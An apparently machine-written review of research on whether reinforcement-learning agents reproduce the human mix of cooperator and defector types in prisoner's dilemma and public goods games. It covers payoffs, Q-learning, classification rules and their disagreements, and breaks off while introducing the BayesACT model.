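# Can reinforcement-learning agents reproduce the human mix of player types in social dilemmas?

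## What are social dilemmas, player types and reinforcement-learning agents?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates. *Translucent Players* (2014) lists climate protection, the depletion of natural resources and price competition as examples. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (Jung and Hoey, 2017) adds jumping a queue and cutting off another driver. Researchers have studied how people play small games with this structure since 1950. Players cooperate more than a theory of pure self-interest predicts. Some nearly always defect, a few nearly always cooperate, and many cooperate depending on what others do.

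Computer programs that learn from reward can play the same games. Anyone who wants to use them as stand-ins for people, for example in a simulated market or election, needs to know whether a population of them divides in the same way as people do. This is separate from whether they play well. Jung and Hoey wanted agents that could join a mixed society of people and machines, so they looked for the strategy that best resembles human play rather than the one that earns most.

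### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets S, the "sucker's payoff". The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Jung and Hoey give the example T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Defecting then yields 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. Many definitions, including the one in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), also require that 2R > T + S. Otherwise, two players could do better by taking turns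 exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

Repetition lets players reward or punish each other for earlier choices. But if self-interested players know the number of rounds, they defect in the last one because their choice can no longer be rewarded or punished. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and so on back to the start. People do not behave like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that they play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the final few rounds. Experimenters who want to prevent players from reasoning backward from a known last round let the game continue after each round with a fixed probability δ. Mathematically, this is the same as an endless game in which each player multiplies the next round's payoff by δ, the discount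 factor.

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, cooperating throughout is worth 2/(1 − δ). Defecting now gives 3 in this round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). The two are equal at δ = 1/2, and above that value a purely selfish player does better to cooperate.

In the networked prisoner's dilemma, each player has several neighbours and chooses one action per round, which applies to all of them. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 volunteers on a virtual 13-by-13 grid whose edges joined up, so everyone had eight neighbours. Each pairing paid 7 cents for mutual cooperation, 10 cents for defecting against a cooperator and nothing to anyone facing a defector. A player with three cooperating neighbours earned 21 cents by cooperating and 30 by defecting.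 This is a weak prisoner's dilemma because P equals S, so a player whose neighbours all defect loses nothing by cooperating. Other network experiments keep P above S. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, the payoffs were 8, 6, 2 and 0, so a player facing a defector earned 2 less by cooperating than by defecting. In either version, a player cannot punish one neighbour without punishing the rest.

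The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group and usually lets players cooperate by degrees. Each of n players receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor m and shares the result equally. In the linear version, in the form that Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use, a player's payoff is

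payoff = endowment − own contribution + μ × (sum of all contributions),

where μ = m/n is what each contributed unit returns to each player. The game is a dilemma when m lies between 1 and n: a contributed unit then returns less than one unit to the giver and more than one to the group. Suppose four players have 20 units each and m is 1.6, so that μ is 0.4. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 20. If all contribute everything, each gets 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one of them holds back while the other three give all they have, the free rider gets 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the others get 24.

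### Player types and what an average hides

A player type summarises how someone behaved, according to a stated sorting rule. Grujić and colleagues first separated out the players who always defected or always cooperated. They then labelled players "mostly" defectors or "mostly" cooperators if they chose one action more than two thirds of the time, regardless of how many neighbours had cooperated. They called the remaining players moody conditional cooperators. A conditional cooperator, in the usual sense, cooperates more when others cooperate more. The moody kind does so mainly after cooperating in the previous round. After defecting, these players rarely cooperated, and did so slightly less often when more of their neighbours had cooperated.

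The types a study finds depend heavily on the rule it uses to classify players, so a statement about types means little without that rule. Hausladen and colleagues first sorted 2,938 participants in public goods games by their opening contribution alone. They classified those who gave at most a tenth of the endowment as free riders, those who gave at least nine tenths as full contributors, and everyone in between as conditional cooperators. First-round players have not yet seen any contributions to respond to, but opening contributions correlate with types measured in other ways. For the ten-round games in the same data, they then grouped players by the shape of their whole contribution history and found six clusters, including one of people who kept switching between cooperation and defection.

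Groups with the same cooperation rate can contain different mixes of player types, so the rate alone, though easier to report, does not fully describe a group. For example, ten players who cooperate 40% of the time overall across 50 rounds might be identical, each cooperating with probability 0.4 in every round, or four might always cooperate and six always defect. In the identical group, chance alone would give nearly every player between 13 and 27 cooperative rounds, while in the divided group every player would have either 0 or 50. The groups would also respond differently to an intervention. Replacing one member of the divided group could raise or lower cooperation by ten percentage points, whereas in the identical group it makes no difference which member leaves.

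In field data, averages also hide differences between groups. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports public goods games in 134 Honduran villages, where groups settled into either low or high contributions. About one in twelve players overall were free riders, but they made up about a quarter of the low-contribution cluster and almost none of the high-contribution cluster.

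### How a reinforcement-learning agent works

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. It observes a state (the information it has when it chooses), takes an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In a game, the reward is normally the payoff, and the agent's environment includes the other players, who may be learning too.

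Q-learning is the method that recurs most often in this literature. The agent keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action, and each cell, written Q(s, a), holds an estimate of the long-run reward for taking action a in state s. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, let the state be what the two players did in the previous round. That gives four states and two actions, so the whole agent comes down to eight numbers. After each round the agent changes one of them:

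new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + δ × highest Q in the next state].

The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The discount factor δ sets how much the future counts.

Suppose an agent uses their baseline learning rate of 0.15 in one of their games, with T = 50, R = 40, P = 25, S = 12 and δ = 0.9. Both players have just cooperated, and the agent's estimates for that state are 380 for cooperating and 370 for defecting. The agent tries defecting, the partner cooperates, and the agent collects 50, the largest payoff in the game. The next state is "I defected, the other cooperated", where the best estimate is only 260 because the partner has tended to retaliate. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation therefore falls from 370 to 0.85 × 370 + 0.15 × (50 + 0.9 × 260) = 314.5 + 42.6 = 357.1, even though the defection succeeded. If δ were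 zero, the calculation would leave out the retaliation, and the estimates against a partner who cooperates would drift towards 50 for defecting and 40 for cooperating.

When cooperation has the higher estimate, the agent usually cooperates, but with some probability it picks an action at random. This is called exploration, and without it the estimates for neglected actions would never improve. Kasberger and colleagues reduce this probability towards zero during training. Other methods include deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, and the older aspiration learning, which simply makes an action more likely when its payoff exceeds a target level.

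The choice of state limits which types an agent can become. Zheng and colleagues point out that in many models the agent's state is only its own previous action. Once such an agent stops learning, it cannot be a conditional cooperator, because its policy has no input for what others did. It can respond to them only by continuing to update its table.

A learning rule is also distinct from the policy it produces. The update formula above is neither cooperative nor selfish. Kasberger and colleagues trained pairs of agents until neither policy had changed for 100 million rounds (or until a billion rounds had passed), then froze the policies and recorded 1,000 rounds of play. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting with new random starting values, and under some settings the same rule produced different policies in different pairs. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated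 Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that, under broad conditions, Q-learners playing against each other reach a cooperative policy even though they could also have settled into permanent mutual defection. The claim that Q-learners are defectors is therefore true at best for particular payoffs, settings and starting points. Learning and settled play are harder to separate in people, because a laboratory record contains both together.

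### Five named strategies

With two actions in each of four states, there are 16 possible policies, or 32 counting the opening move. Five have names used throughout the literature. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and each column heading gives the player's own last action first.

| Strategy | Opening move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
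| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects in every later round. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last action after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (P or S), so it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.

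Any two of the four strategies that open with C will cooperate in every round unless a player makes a mistake, so they can be told apart only after someone defects by accident. If this happens between two tit-for-tat players, they alternate defections indefinitely, while two grim-trigger players never cooperate again. Two win-stay-lose-shift players both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. However, a player who always defects can exploit win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates in every second round and gives the defector the temptation payoff each time.

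These definitions apply to the two-player game. On a network, a player has no single partner to copy, and Jung and Hoey note that a network of plain tit-for-tat players ends in full cooperation or full defection within a few rounds. Network researchers therefore tend to describe behaviour by how often a player cooperates and how that changes with the number of cooperating neighbours.

### Three ways to match people

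A claim that learning agents behave like people in a social dilemma may mean that the agents match people's average level of cooperation, average response to what others do, or distribution of player types. Evidence for one kind of match is often weak evidence for another.

The most common claims are about the level of cooperation. The strict form is that agents cooperate as often as people do, and the loose form is that the two rates rise and fall together across conditions. Neither form covers which individuals cooperate. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared Q-learners with human subjects across many experimental treatments and found a strong similarity in the conditions under which the two cooperate. This supports only the loose form, because the comparison rests on a correlation. If people cooperate in 20, 40 and 60% of rounds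 under three sets of payoffs and agents cooperate in 5, 25 and 45%, the correlation is perfect, but the agents' rate is 15 percentage points too low each time.

Matching the average response is more demanding, but a group of agents can do it even if the individual agents behave differently from the individual people. If people cooperate on average 20% of the time when none of their neighbours did and 40% when half of them did, ten identical players with those two probabilities would produce this pattern. So would a group in which two players always cooperate, six always defect and two cooperate only when at least half their neighbours have.

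Matching the mix of player types also doesn't guarantee matching the level of cooperation. If a rule groups together everyone who cooperates between one third and two thirds of the time, a population that cooperates 35% of the time and one that cooperates 65% of the time can have identical type shares.

Grujić and colleagues in effect tested these distinctions. Cooperation among their volunteers settled at around 20%. They first simulated a population in which every player followed the average response of the whole group. Cooperation settled at 28% using the responses from one part of the experiment and 22% using those from another. They then simulated a population with the five observed types in their observed numbers and got 28% and 23% respectively, so the level of cooperation does not distinguish the two models. But the identical players' earnings varied much less than the volunteers'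 did, and the number of cooperative choices per player had a single peak, without the persistent defectors and cooperators at the ends. The mixed population came close to the volunteers on both measures.

The mixture is thus needed to explain the human data, at least in that experiment. However, Grujić and colleagues put it in by hand as a starting condition. Learning agents reproduce the human types only if they arrive at the mixture through their own learning.

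## Which types do people fall into, and how are they sorted?

### Five types on a lattice

Grujić and colleagues ran their experiment in three phases with the same 169 people. In experiment 1, each player kept the same eight neighbours for 47 rounds. In the 60-round control phase, the computer gave everyone new neighbours after each round. In experiment 2, players were rearranged and again kept the same neighbours for 58 rounds. The players knew about all three set-ups beforehand but not how long each would last, and they saw the two actions only as "blue" and "yellow".

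Cooperation started above 50% in experiment 1 and took about 25 rounds to reach a steady level. It started at 32% in experiment 2 and settled sooner. In the control phase it fluctuated around 20% throughout. The researchers sorted the players separately for each phase:

| Phase | Pure cooperators | Mostly cooperators | Conditional cooperators | Mostly defectors | Pure defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
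| Experiment 1 | 1 | 2 | 125 | 26 | 15 |
| Control | 1 | 2 | 92 | 36 | 38 |
| Experiment 2 | 6 | 3 | 91 | 36 | 33 |

Since these are the same people, at least 34 of them must have changed label between experiments 1 and 2. The number may be higher, because moves in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Most of the net movement was towards defection, although the number of pure cooperators also rose. Grujić and colleagues attribute the change to learning, since by experiment 2 the players had a clearer idea of how they wanted to play. If that is right, the counts for experiment 1 include many people who had not yet settled on a strategy.

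The two-thirds rule for "mostly" players is ambiguous because it applies "in any context", where the context is the number of neighbours, from zero to eight, who cooperated in the previous round. This can mean that a player passed the two-thirds mark in each context separately, or over all rounds together. Someone who defects in 75% of all rounds but cooperates in half of the rounds that follow four or more cooperating neighbours is a conditional cooperator on the first reading and a mostly defector on the second.

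The first reading fits better with the idea of a type that ignores its neighbours, but it is hard to apply. If each of the eight neighbours cooperates independently 20% of the time, five or more will cooperate in about one round in a hundred, and more than half of the players would never meet that situation in 58 rounds. Anyone applying the rule to artificial agents has to decide how to handle situations that an agent never meets.

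The pure types are fragile because the computer sometimes chose for players. If a player did not choose within 30 seconds, the computer repeated their last action 80% of the time and reversed it otherwise. This was rare. In over 90% of rounds, the computer made at most four of the 169 choices. But if those choices counted towards a player's type, a single reversal was enough to turn a pure defector into a mostly defector.

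Players who fit no other type are classed as conditional cooperators, so someone who tossed a coin in every round would count as one. The evidence that they respond to their neighbours comes from their pooled choices, so it applies to the group, not to each member. The "moody" response was clearest in experiment 2, where players who had just cooperated did so again more than half the time if at least three neighbours had cooperated. The link with neighbours' behaviour disappeared when the researchers randomly reassigned players' positions a thousand times while keeping their choices the same, so the overall cooperation rate does not explain it.

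In the control phase, by contrast, conditional cooperators who had just cooperated became less likely to cooperate again as the number of cooperating neighbours rose. They were about to meet new neighbours, so they could not reciprocate. The 92 people counted as conditional cooperators in this phase therefore do not fit the ordinary meaning of the term. They have that label only because they did not cooperate or defect consistently enough to be classed as cooperators or defectors.

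Two other explanations of the pooled response had little support. One was that players started as conditional cooperators and gradually gave up. The response would then come mainly from the early rounds, but Grujić and colleagues found the same response in the first 20 and last 20 rounds of experiment 2. In experiment 1, the only change was a fall in the chance of returning to cooperation after a defection. The other explanation was that players copied whichever neighbour had earned most. More than 70% of choices were consistent with this, but the share was about the same in the randomly rearranged data.

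The types also explain why earnings varied more among the volunteers than among the simulation's identical players, whose good and bad luck largely evened out over the rounds. In the experiment, the "pure" and "mostly" types made up 26% of players in the first phase and 46% in the last. Their choices hardly depended on their neighbours, so nothing moved their earnings towards the average.

### Asking people for a whole schedule

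A record of play contains a person's responses only to the situations that happened to arise. The strategy method, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967, gets around this by asking people in advance what they would do in every situation. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, adapted it to a public goods game with groups of four, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 tokens to every member for each token contributed. It works as follows:

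1. Each player decides how many tokens to contribute without knowing what the others will do. This is the unconditional contribution.
2. Each player fills in a table with 21 entries, stating what he or she would contribute if the other three gave 0 tokens on average, 1 token, 2 tokens and so on up to 20.
3. The throw of a die selects one member of each group. For this person the table counts, and for the other three the unconditional contribution counts.
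4. The computer averages the three unconditional contributions, rounds the result and looks up the matching entry in the selected player's table.

Suppose the three others contribute 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6. If the selected player's table has a 5 in the row for 6, the group's total is 23 tokens. Any entry might count, so a careless answer can cost money. The players play only once, so they have no reason to contribute now to encourage others later. A purely selfish person should therefore enter zero in all 21 rows.

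Of the 44 Zurich students who took part, 13 would have given nothing regardless of what the others gave, and Fischbacher and colleagues classified them as free riders. Another 22 were conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose with those of the others, either steadily or with small deviations from a statistically clear upward trend. Six had "hump-shaped" schedules, in which they roughly matched the others up to an average of 10 tokens and then gave less and less as that average rose. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. One of them was not counted as a free rider because he or she would have given a single token whatever the others did.

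Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most deviations were downward, and just 11.9% of the entries in this group's tables were higher than the average they responded to. The researchers used this to explain why contributions in repeated games usually decline. Free riders lower the average, conditional cooperators respond by giving less, and their own shortfall lowers it further. Even without that shortfall, free riding can cause a steep decline. Suppose three players exactly match the others' previous average and a fourth gives nothing. If the three start with 10 tokens each, they each give 6.7 in the next round, then 4.4, then 3.0, so contributions fall by a third every round.

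Thöni and Volk (2018, *Conditional cooperation*) collected 17 replications of this experiment, with more than 7,000 individual observations. They refined the definitions of the types and sorted everyone again, because earlier studies had not always used the same criteria. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people would give a substantial amount regardless of what others gave. Hausladen and colleagues report the shares as 61.3% conditional cooperators, 19.2% free riders and 10.4% "triangle cooperators" (people with hump-shaped schedules). The remaining 9% or so fit none of these types.

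Hausladen and colleagues also compare these shares with those of their own participants, whom they sort by opening contribution. In that comparison, they list the 10.4% who are triangle cooperators as full contributors. This must be a mistake, because triangle cooperators give little when the others give everything. The mistake also hides a difference between the two kinds of data. In their repeated games, 27.6% of people opened by contributing at least 90% of their endowment. Many of them may have hoped to encourage others to cooperate in later rounds, which is pointless in a game played once.

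### One schedule, several labels

Researchers sort schedules into types because there are too many different ones to describe individually. In *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) recall from their earlier work that 551 people in strategy-method experiments submitted 397 different schedules, 381 of which came from only one person each. The only two schedules that were at all common were giving nothing in every row and matching the others exactly.

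Fischbacher and colleagues used what can be called the correlation rule. Someone with zeros in every row is a free rider, and someone whose contributions have a clearly positive rank correlation with the others' average is a conditional cooperator. The size of the contributions doesn't matter. The researchers identified hump-shaped schedules by eye.

Fallucchi and colleagues compared this with a rule that assigns each person to the nearest of five model schedules: giving nothing ("own-maximisers"), giving half of what the others give ("weak conditional cooperators"), matching the others exactly ("strong conditional cooperators"), giving 10 tokens (mid-range contributors) and giving all 20 (unconditional high contributors). The nearest model is the one with the smallest total absolute difference from the person's schedule over all 21 rows.

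Houser and Kurzban (2003), in *Conditional Cooperation and Group Dynamics*, used a third rule, based on a slope and an intercept, to sort people by their actual play. They put 84 people into groups of four and gave each person 50 tokens per game. All four first chose a contribution at the same time. Then, one by one, they learned the current total and could change their own contribution. The game had a 5% chance of ending after each of these turns, and only the final contributions counted for payment. Everyone played at least seven games with changing partners, so there were many pairs of numbers for each person: the others' average contribution and the person's own contribution in response.

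The researchers fitted a straight line to each person's pairs:

own contribution = intercept + slope × average contribution of the others.

The intercept estimates what the person gives when the others give nothing, and the slope is how much more the person gives for each extra token in the others' average contribution. A person is a free rider if the line stays below half the endowment over the whole range, a cooperator if it stays at or above half, and a conditional cooperator if it crosses the halfway mark and slopes upward. Houser and Kurzban classified 63% as conditional cooperators and 20% as free riders. They called the 50% cut-off "obviously arbitrary" but thought the resulting groups behaved as expected.

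To illustrate how much the choice of rule matters, the following table applies all three to some invented schedules in a 20-token game. For the fitted line, every average is equally likely.

| Contribution | Correlation rule | Nearest-pattern rule | Slope-and-intercept rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | Other | Own-maximiser | Free rider |
| Always 4 | Other | Weak conditional cooperator | Free rider |
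| 0 if the others average less than 10, otherwise 1 | Conditional cooperator | Own-maximiser | Free rider |
| 2 plus 30% of the others' average | Conditional cooperator | Weak conditional cooperator | Free rider |
| Matches the others up to 10, then falls back to 0 | Hump-shaped | Weak conditional cooperator | Free rider |
| Always 10 | Other | Mid-range contributor | Cooperator |
| Always matches the others | Conditional cooperator | Strong conditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator |

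The rules agree about exact matchers and would agree about people who never give anything, but they disagree about nearly everyone else. The second row shows a particularly odd result, in which someone who always gives 4 tokens counts as a weak conditional cooperator because 4 is closer on average to half of the others' contribution than to zero.

Real data show the same effect on a smaller scale. When Fallucchi and colleagues applied the nearest-pattern rule to the original 44 students from Zurich, 19 were classed as own-maximisers, while the correlation rule had classed 13 as free riders based on the same answers. In their own sample of 148 people, 32.4% were own-maximisers under the nearest-pattern rule and 22.3% were free riders under the correlation rule.

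Kurzban and Houser (2005), in *Experiments investigating cooperative types in humans*, again report 63% "reciprocal types", along with some cooperators and free riders. Because the authors and the percentage are the same, the two reports should probably be treated as one piece of evidence, not as a result and its replication. They also found that the types earned statistically identical amounts, which they interpret as a sign that the population is in a stable equilibrium. Grujić and colleagues also found similar earnings across their types, especially in experiment 2. When earnings are equal, nobody has an obvious reason to change type. But for the mixture to be stable, a type would also have to earn less when it became more common, and equal earnings at one point do not establish that.

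### Sorting the record of repeated play

Most data on social dilemmas, including nearly all data on artificial agents, consist of repeated choices, which are harder to sort into types than schedules are. A person who stops contributing in round 6 may be a conditional cooperator in a group that contributes little, a free rider who waited for the right moment to stop, or someone who has only just understood the game.

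In a finite mixture model, the researcher chooses the types in advance, and each type has its own probability of taking each action. Suppose half of a population are free riders who defect with probability 0.9, and the other half defect with probability 0.5. Someone who defects in eight of ten rounds is then a free rider with probability 0.82. The program finds the shares and probabilities that make the whole data set most likely. Such models often include a "tremble", a chance that the player chooses at random, to account for behaviour that fits none of the types. Strategy frequency estimation, which comes up later in comparisons with Q-learning agents, is a method of the same kind.

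Bayesian classification depends less on a fixed list of types. In the form that Hausladen and colleagues describe, the researcher estimates each person's decision rule and then groups people with similar rules. A related method called Classifier-Lasso estimates the rules and forms the groups in a single step. Hierarchical clustering needs no model of decisions. It starts with each person as a separate cluster, then repeatedly joins the two most similar clusters until a manageable number remain. The researcher then examines and names the remaining clusters.

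Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyzed 12 experiments on the two-player game. They started with all strategies that depend only on the previous round, including those that set a probability of cooperating instead of a definite action. The simplest description that the data did not reject had three types, including defectors and "cautious cooperators".

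All these methods leave some people or choices unexplained. Hausladen and colleagues collected the figures from earlier work and put the range at roughly 16 to 32%:

| Method | What the researchers sorted | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Finite mixture model | Public goods contributions | 18.5% |
| Bayesian classification | Choices in a dynamic decision problem | 24% |
| Classifier-Lasso, same opponents | Play in contests | 32% |
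| Classifier-Lasso, changing opponents | Play in contests | 22% |
| Hierarchical clustering | Strategy-method schedules | 16.5 or 21.2% |

These figures are not really comparable. The 18.5% from Bardsley and Moffatt's mixture model is the initial probability of a random choice, not a share of people, and it fell as players gained experience. The Bayesian study and the two rows on contests are not about public goods games. The higher figure for hierarchical clustering includes the 4.7% who gave a lot unconditionally, who shouldn't really count as unexplained. That higher figure also makes the study's shares add up to 104.7%, so 16.5% is probably the right number. The two Classifier-Lasso rows come from the same study and method, but the unexplained share differs by ten percentage points depending on whether people kept the same opponents.

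Sorting the same people by two rules gives better evidence that the method matters. Under the correlation rule, 37 of the 148 people (25%) in Fallucchi and colleagues' sample were neither free riders nor conditional cooperators, and none of the 37 had a clearly hump-shaped schedule. The nearest-pattern rule leaves nobody unclassified because it assigns everyone to the closest pattern, but it doesn't explain any more about what those 37 people were doing.

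### Trajectories, intentions and "Switchers"

Hausladen and colleagues wanted to understand the people whom other researchers had labeled "confused" or "other". They collected 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants in public goods games of 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds, and argued that earlier clustering had used the wrong measure of similarity.

The usual approach compares two players round by round. Consider these three contribution histories in a six-round game:

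- Anna: 20, 20, 0, 0, 0, 0
- Ben: 20, 20, 20, 20, 0, 0
- Carla: 20, 20, 0, 0, 20, 20

Ben and Carla each differ from Anna by 20 tokens in two rounds, so each is at a distance of 40 from her. But Ben did the same thing as Anna, only later, perhaps because his group kept cooperating for longer, while Carla stopped cooperating and then started again. Dynamic time warping, a method for comparing sequences whose timing differs, can match one round in a history to several rounds in another, as long as the order stays the same. It can match Anna's first two rounds to Ben's first four, and her last four to his last two, which reduces the distance between them to zero. Carla's return to cooperation can't be matched to Anna's history this way, so her distance from Anna stays at 40.

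The researchers compared two sequences for each person in this way: the person's own contributions and the average contributions of the rest of the group. They found six clusters in the ten-round games. One consisted of persistent free riders, and another of people who kept contributing a lot in cooperative groups. People in the third also contributed a lot but had less generous partners. In the fourth, contributions started near the maximum and then collapsed abruptly, which could happen in almost any round. In the fifth, contributions declined more gradually and reached zero towards the end. In the sixth, they went up and down, often from one round to the next.

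To interpret the clusters, Hausladen and colleagues used hierarchical inverse Q-learning. An ordinary Q-learning agent is given rewards and learns how to act. Inverse Q-learning starts with a record of actions and searches for the rewards under which a learner would most probably have chosen them. The hierarchical version allows several sets of rewards, called latent intentions. A player acts on only one in each round and has some probability of switching to another between rounds. Going from one intention to two improved the fit most, so the researchers used two, one cooperative and one defecting. For each round, the model gives the probability that the player was acting on the cooperative intention.

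For persistent free riders and steady cooperators, this probability barely changed after the first few rounds. In the erratic cluster, the chance of changing intention was about 50% in every round. Hausladen and colleagues call these people "Switchers". They looked for similar clusters in the other games using three criteria: a correlation below 0.15 between one round's intention and the next, a switching rate above 0.35, and a reversal of the more likely intention in more than a quarter of rounds. The clusters that met all three contained 628 people, 21.4% of the total.

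A large group of people clearly make contributions that swing widely between rounds, but it is less clear that they are switching intentions. A player who chose at random between giving everything and giving nothing would show no correlation from one round to the next and would change about half the time, which would pass all three tests. The Switchers' contributions also correlated only weakly with those of their group (0.14, compared with 0.41 for everyone else), as we would expect from random play. Hausladen and colleagues reject the idea that this is noise, partly because the Switchers form a distinct cluster, but people who play at random may well cluster together too. They also advise patience after a Switcher defects, since cooperation often returns. Cooperation would also often return if the Switcher were playing at random, but patience would not make it more likely.

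The 21.4% depends heavily on which games were included in the data. Switchers made up 41% of participants in 7-round games, 34% in 10-round games, 10% in 20-round games and none in 30-round games, and nearly three quarters of them came from the shortest games. The researchers suggest that people experiment at first and then commit, which is plausible and fits what happened between the first and last phases on the lattice. However, different people played the games of different lengths. A seven-round game also has only six transitions per person from which to judge stability, and estimates of correlation between successive rounds tend to be too low in short series, so part of the trend could be due to measurement.

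The clusters are stable but overlap a good deal. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 random samples of 80% of the participants, the groupings agreed closely with the original, scoring 0.86 on average, where 1 means identical and 0 means chance agreement. But the six clusters account for only 29.5% of the variation between trajectories, and 26.9% of participants were closer to another cluster than to their own. The stability does not mean that people come in six distinct kinds, because an algorithm can also divide a smooth spread of behaviour at the same places every time.

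### Are the types real?

The strongest candidates for real types are the free riders and the exact matchers. In the strategy method, people fill in a schedule of 21 entries, each with 21 possible values, yet about a fifth of them enter all zeros and between 7 and 10% match the others exactly. These two groups can be seen without a sorting rule. The rest are much more like a continuum, with hundreds of schedules each submitted by only one person.

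Types are also more credible if they help predict what people do in other games. Fallucchi and colleagues tested this by having their 148 participants fill in schedules for three more games, in which even a selfish player gains by contributing something. In one of them the best selfish contribution was always 7 tokens, so a player whose group members gave only 3 would benefit everyone, including themselves, by giving 7 instead of matching the others. People classified as own-maximisers in the standard game typically gave the selfish amount or close to it in the new games. Strong conditional cooperators typically matched the others when this helped the group and gave the selfish amount when it didn't. In two of the three new games, the schedules of weak conditional cooperators did not differ significantly from those of own-maximisers.

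This result also bears on a long-running dispute about whether conditional cooperators understand the game. In two small experiments, people whose group-mates were computers fell into each type about as often as people in earlier studies with human group-mates, although there is no social reason to be generous to a computer. This suggests that conditional cooperation comes from confusion or a habit of doing what others do. But a confused person who copied the others would have copied low contributions as well, and most strong conditional cooperators did not. Confusion seems a more promising explanation for the weak ones.

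Houser and Kurzban found that people behaved similarly from one game to the next even though their partners changed, and that a group's mix of types was a good predictor of whether it would sustain cooperation. This is good evidence that people differ in lasting ways, at least within a session, but weaker evidence that they fall into separate types, because categories can help predict behavior even if they divide a continuous range at an arbitrary point.

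Some types have not replicated well. Hump-shaped schedules made up 14% of the original Zurich sample and 10.4% of the combined replications, but Fallucchi and colleagues found none among their 148 participants. Their screens displayed what each token would earn in either use, whereas the original experiment asked people to type numbers into a table, so the hump may be related to how people enter their answers. Mid-range contributors made up 15.5% of their participants, compared with about 3 to 7% in three earlier studies.

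In repeated play, a label may also describe a person's partners as much as the person. Hausladen and colleagues separated two clusters of high contributors largely by how much the rest of the group gave. Someone who contributes everything in a generous group may be an unconditional cooperator or a conditional one who never had reason to stop, and no sorting rule can distinguish them from that record alone. The strategy method can, because it records what the person would do if the others gave nothing. Experimenters can get the same information from an artificial agent by freezing its policy and presenting it with every situation, including those that never came up in training.

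## Which agents have been tested against the five human types?

Jung and Hoey made an early explicit attempt to compare a whole population of artificial agents with the five human types. They simulated the networked prisoner's dilemma with two kinds of agent and sorted the simulated players by nearly the same rule that was used for the human volunteers. One kind, BayesACT, chooses its actions by combining culturally shared feelings with payoffs. The other copies its neighbours. Neither learns the value of its actions by trial and error, so the study is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learners.

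### Five regularities of human play

The types were one of five targets. In *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014), Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues re-examined three experiments on square lattices: the 169-player experiment in Madrid that produced the five types, 15 sessions with 16 players each that a group from Plön in Germany organised, and one session with 625 players in Zaragoza. Jung and Hoey drew five regularities from this work:

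1. **Network invariance.** Once players have more than two neighbours, the number of neighbours and the shape of the network hardly affect how much they cooperate.
2. **Declining cooperation.** Cooperation starts at 55 to 70%, falls quickly and levels off well above zero, at 15 to 35% in the three experiments.
3. **Defectors earn more.** The more often a player cooperates, the less he or she tends to earn.
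4. **Moody conditional cooperation.** Most players respond to their neighbours' cooperation mainly after cooperating themselves.
5. **Stratification.** The remaining players divide into the other four types.

The third regularity does not fit well with the 2010 finding by Grujić and colleagues that their types earned similar amounts. The 2014 comparison fits a line to individual earnings in the Madrid data, and on that line someone who always cooperates earns less than someone who never does, by 64% of average earnings. However, the line covers only the first phase of the experiment, and the types' earnings were most similar in the last phase.

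The fifth regularity has the weakest support, because it comes from the Madrid experiment alone. The other two experiments lacked Madrid's large group of pure defectors. Nobody in the Plön sessions cooperated in more than 65% of rounds, so by the two-thirds rule those sessions had neither pure cooperators nor mostly cooperators.

### How BayesACT chooses

BayesACT builds on affect control theory, which the sociologist David Heise developed in the 1970s. In this theory, every identity and action has three ratings between −4.3 and 4.3 for how good, how powerful and how active it seems. The ratings come from surveys. "Friend", for example, is rated 2.75, 1.88 and 1.38, and "scrooge" is rated −2.15, −0.21 and −0.54.

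When one person does something to another, the event changes how good, powerful and active both people and the action seem. That makes nine ratings in all. The theory measures how surprising the event is by its deflection:

deflection = sum over the nine ratings of (impression after the event − usual rating)².

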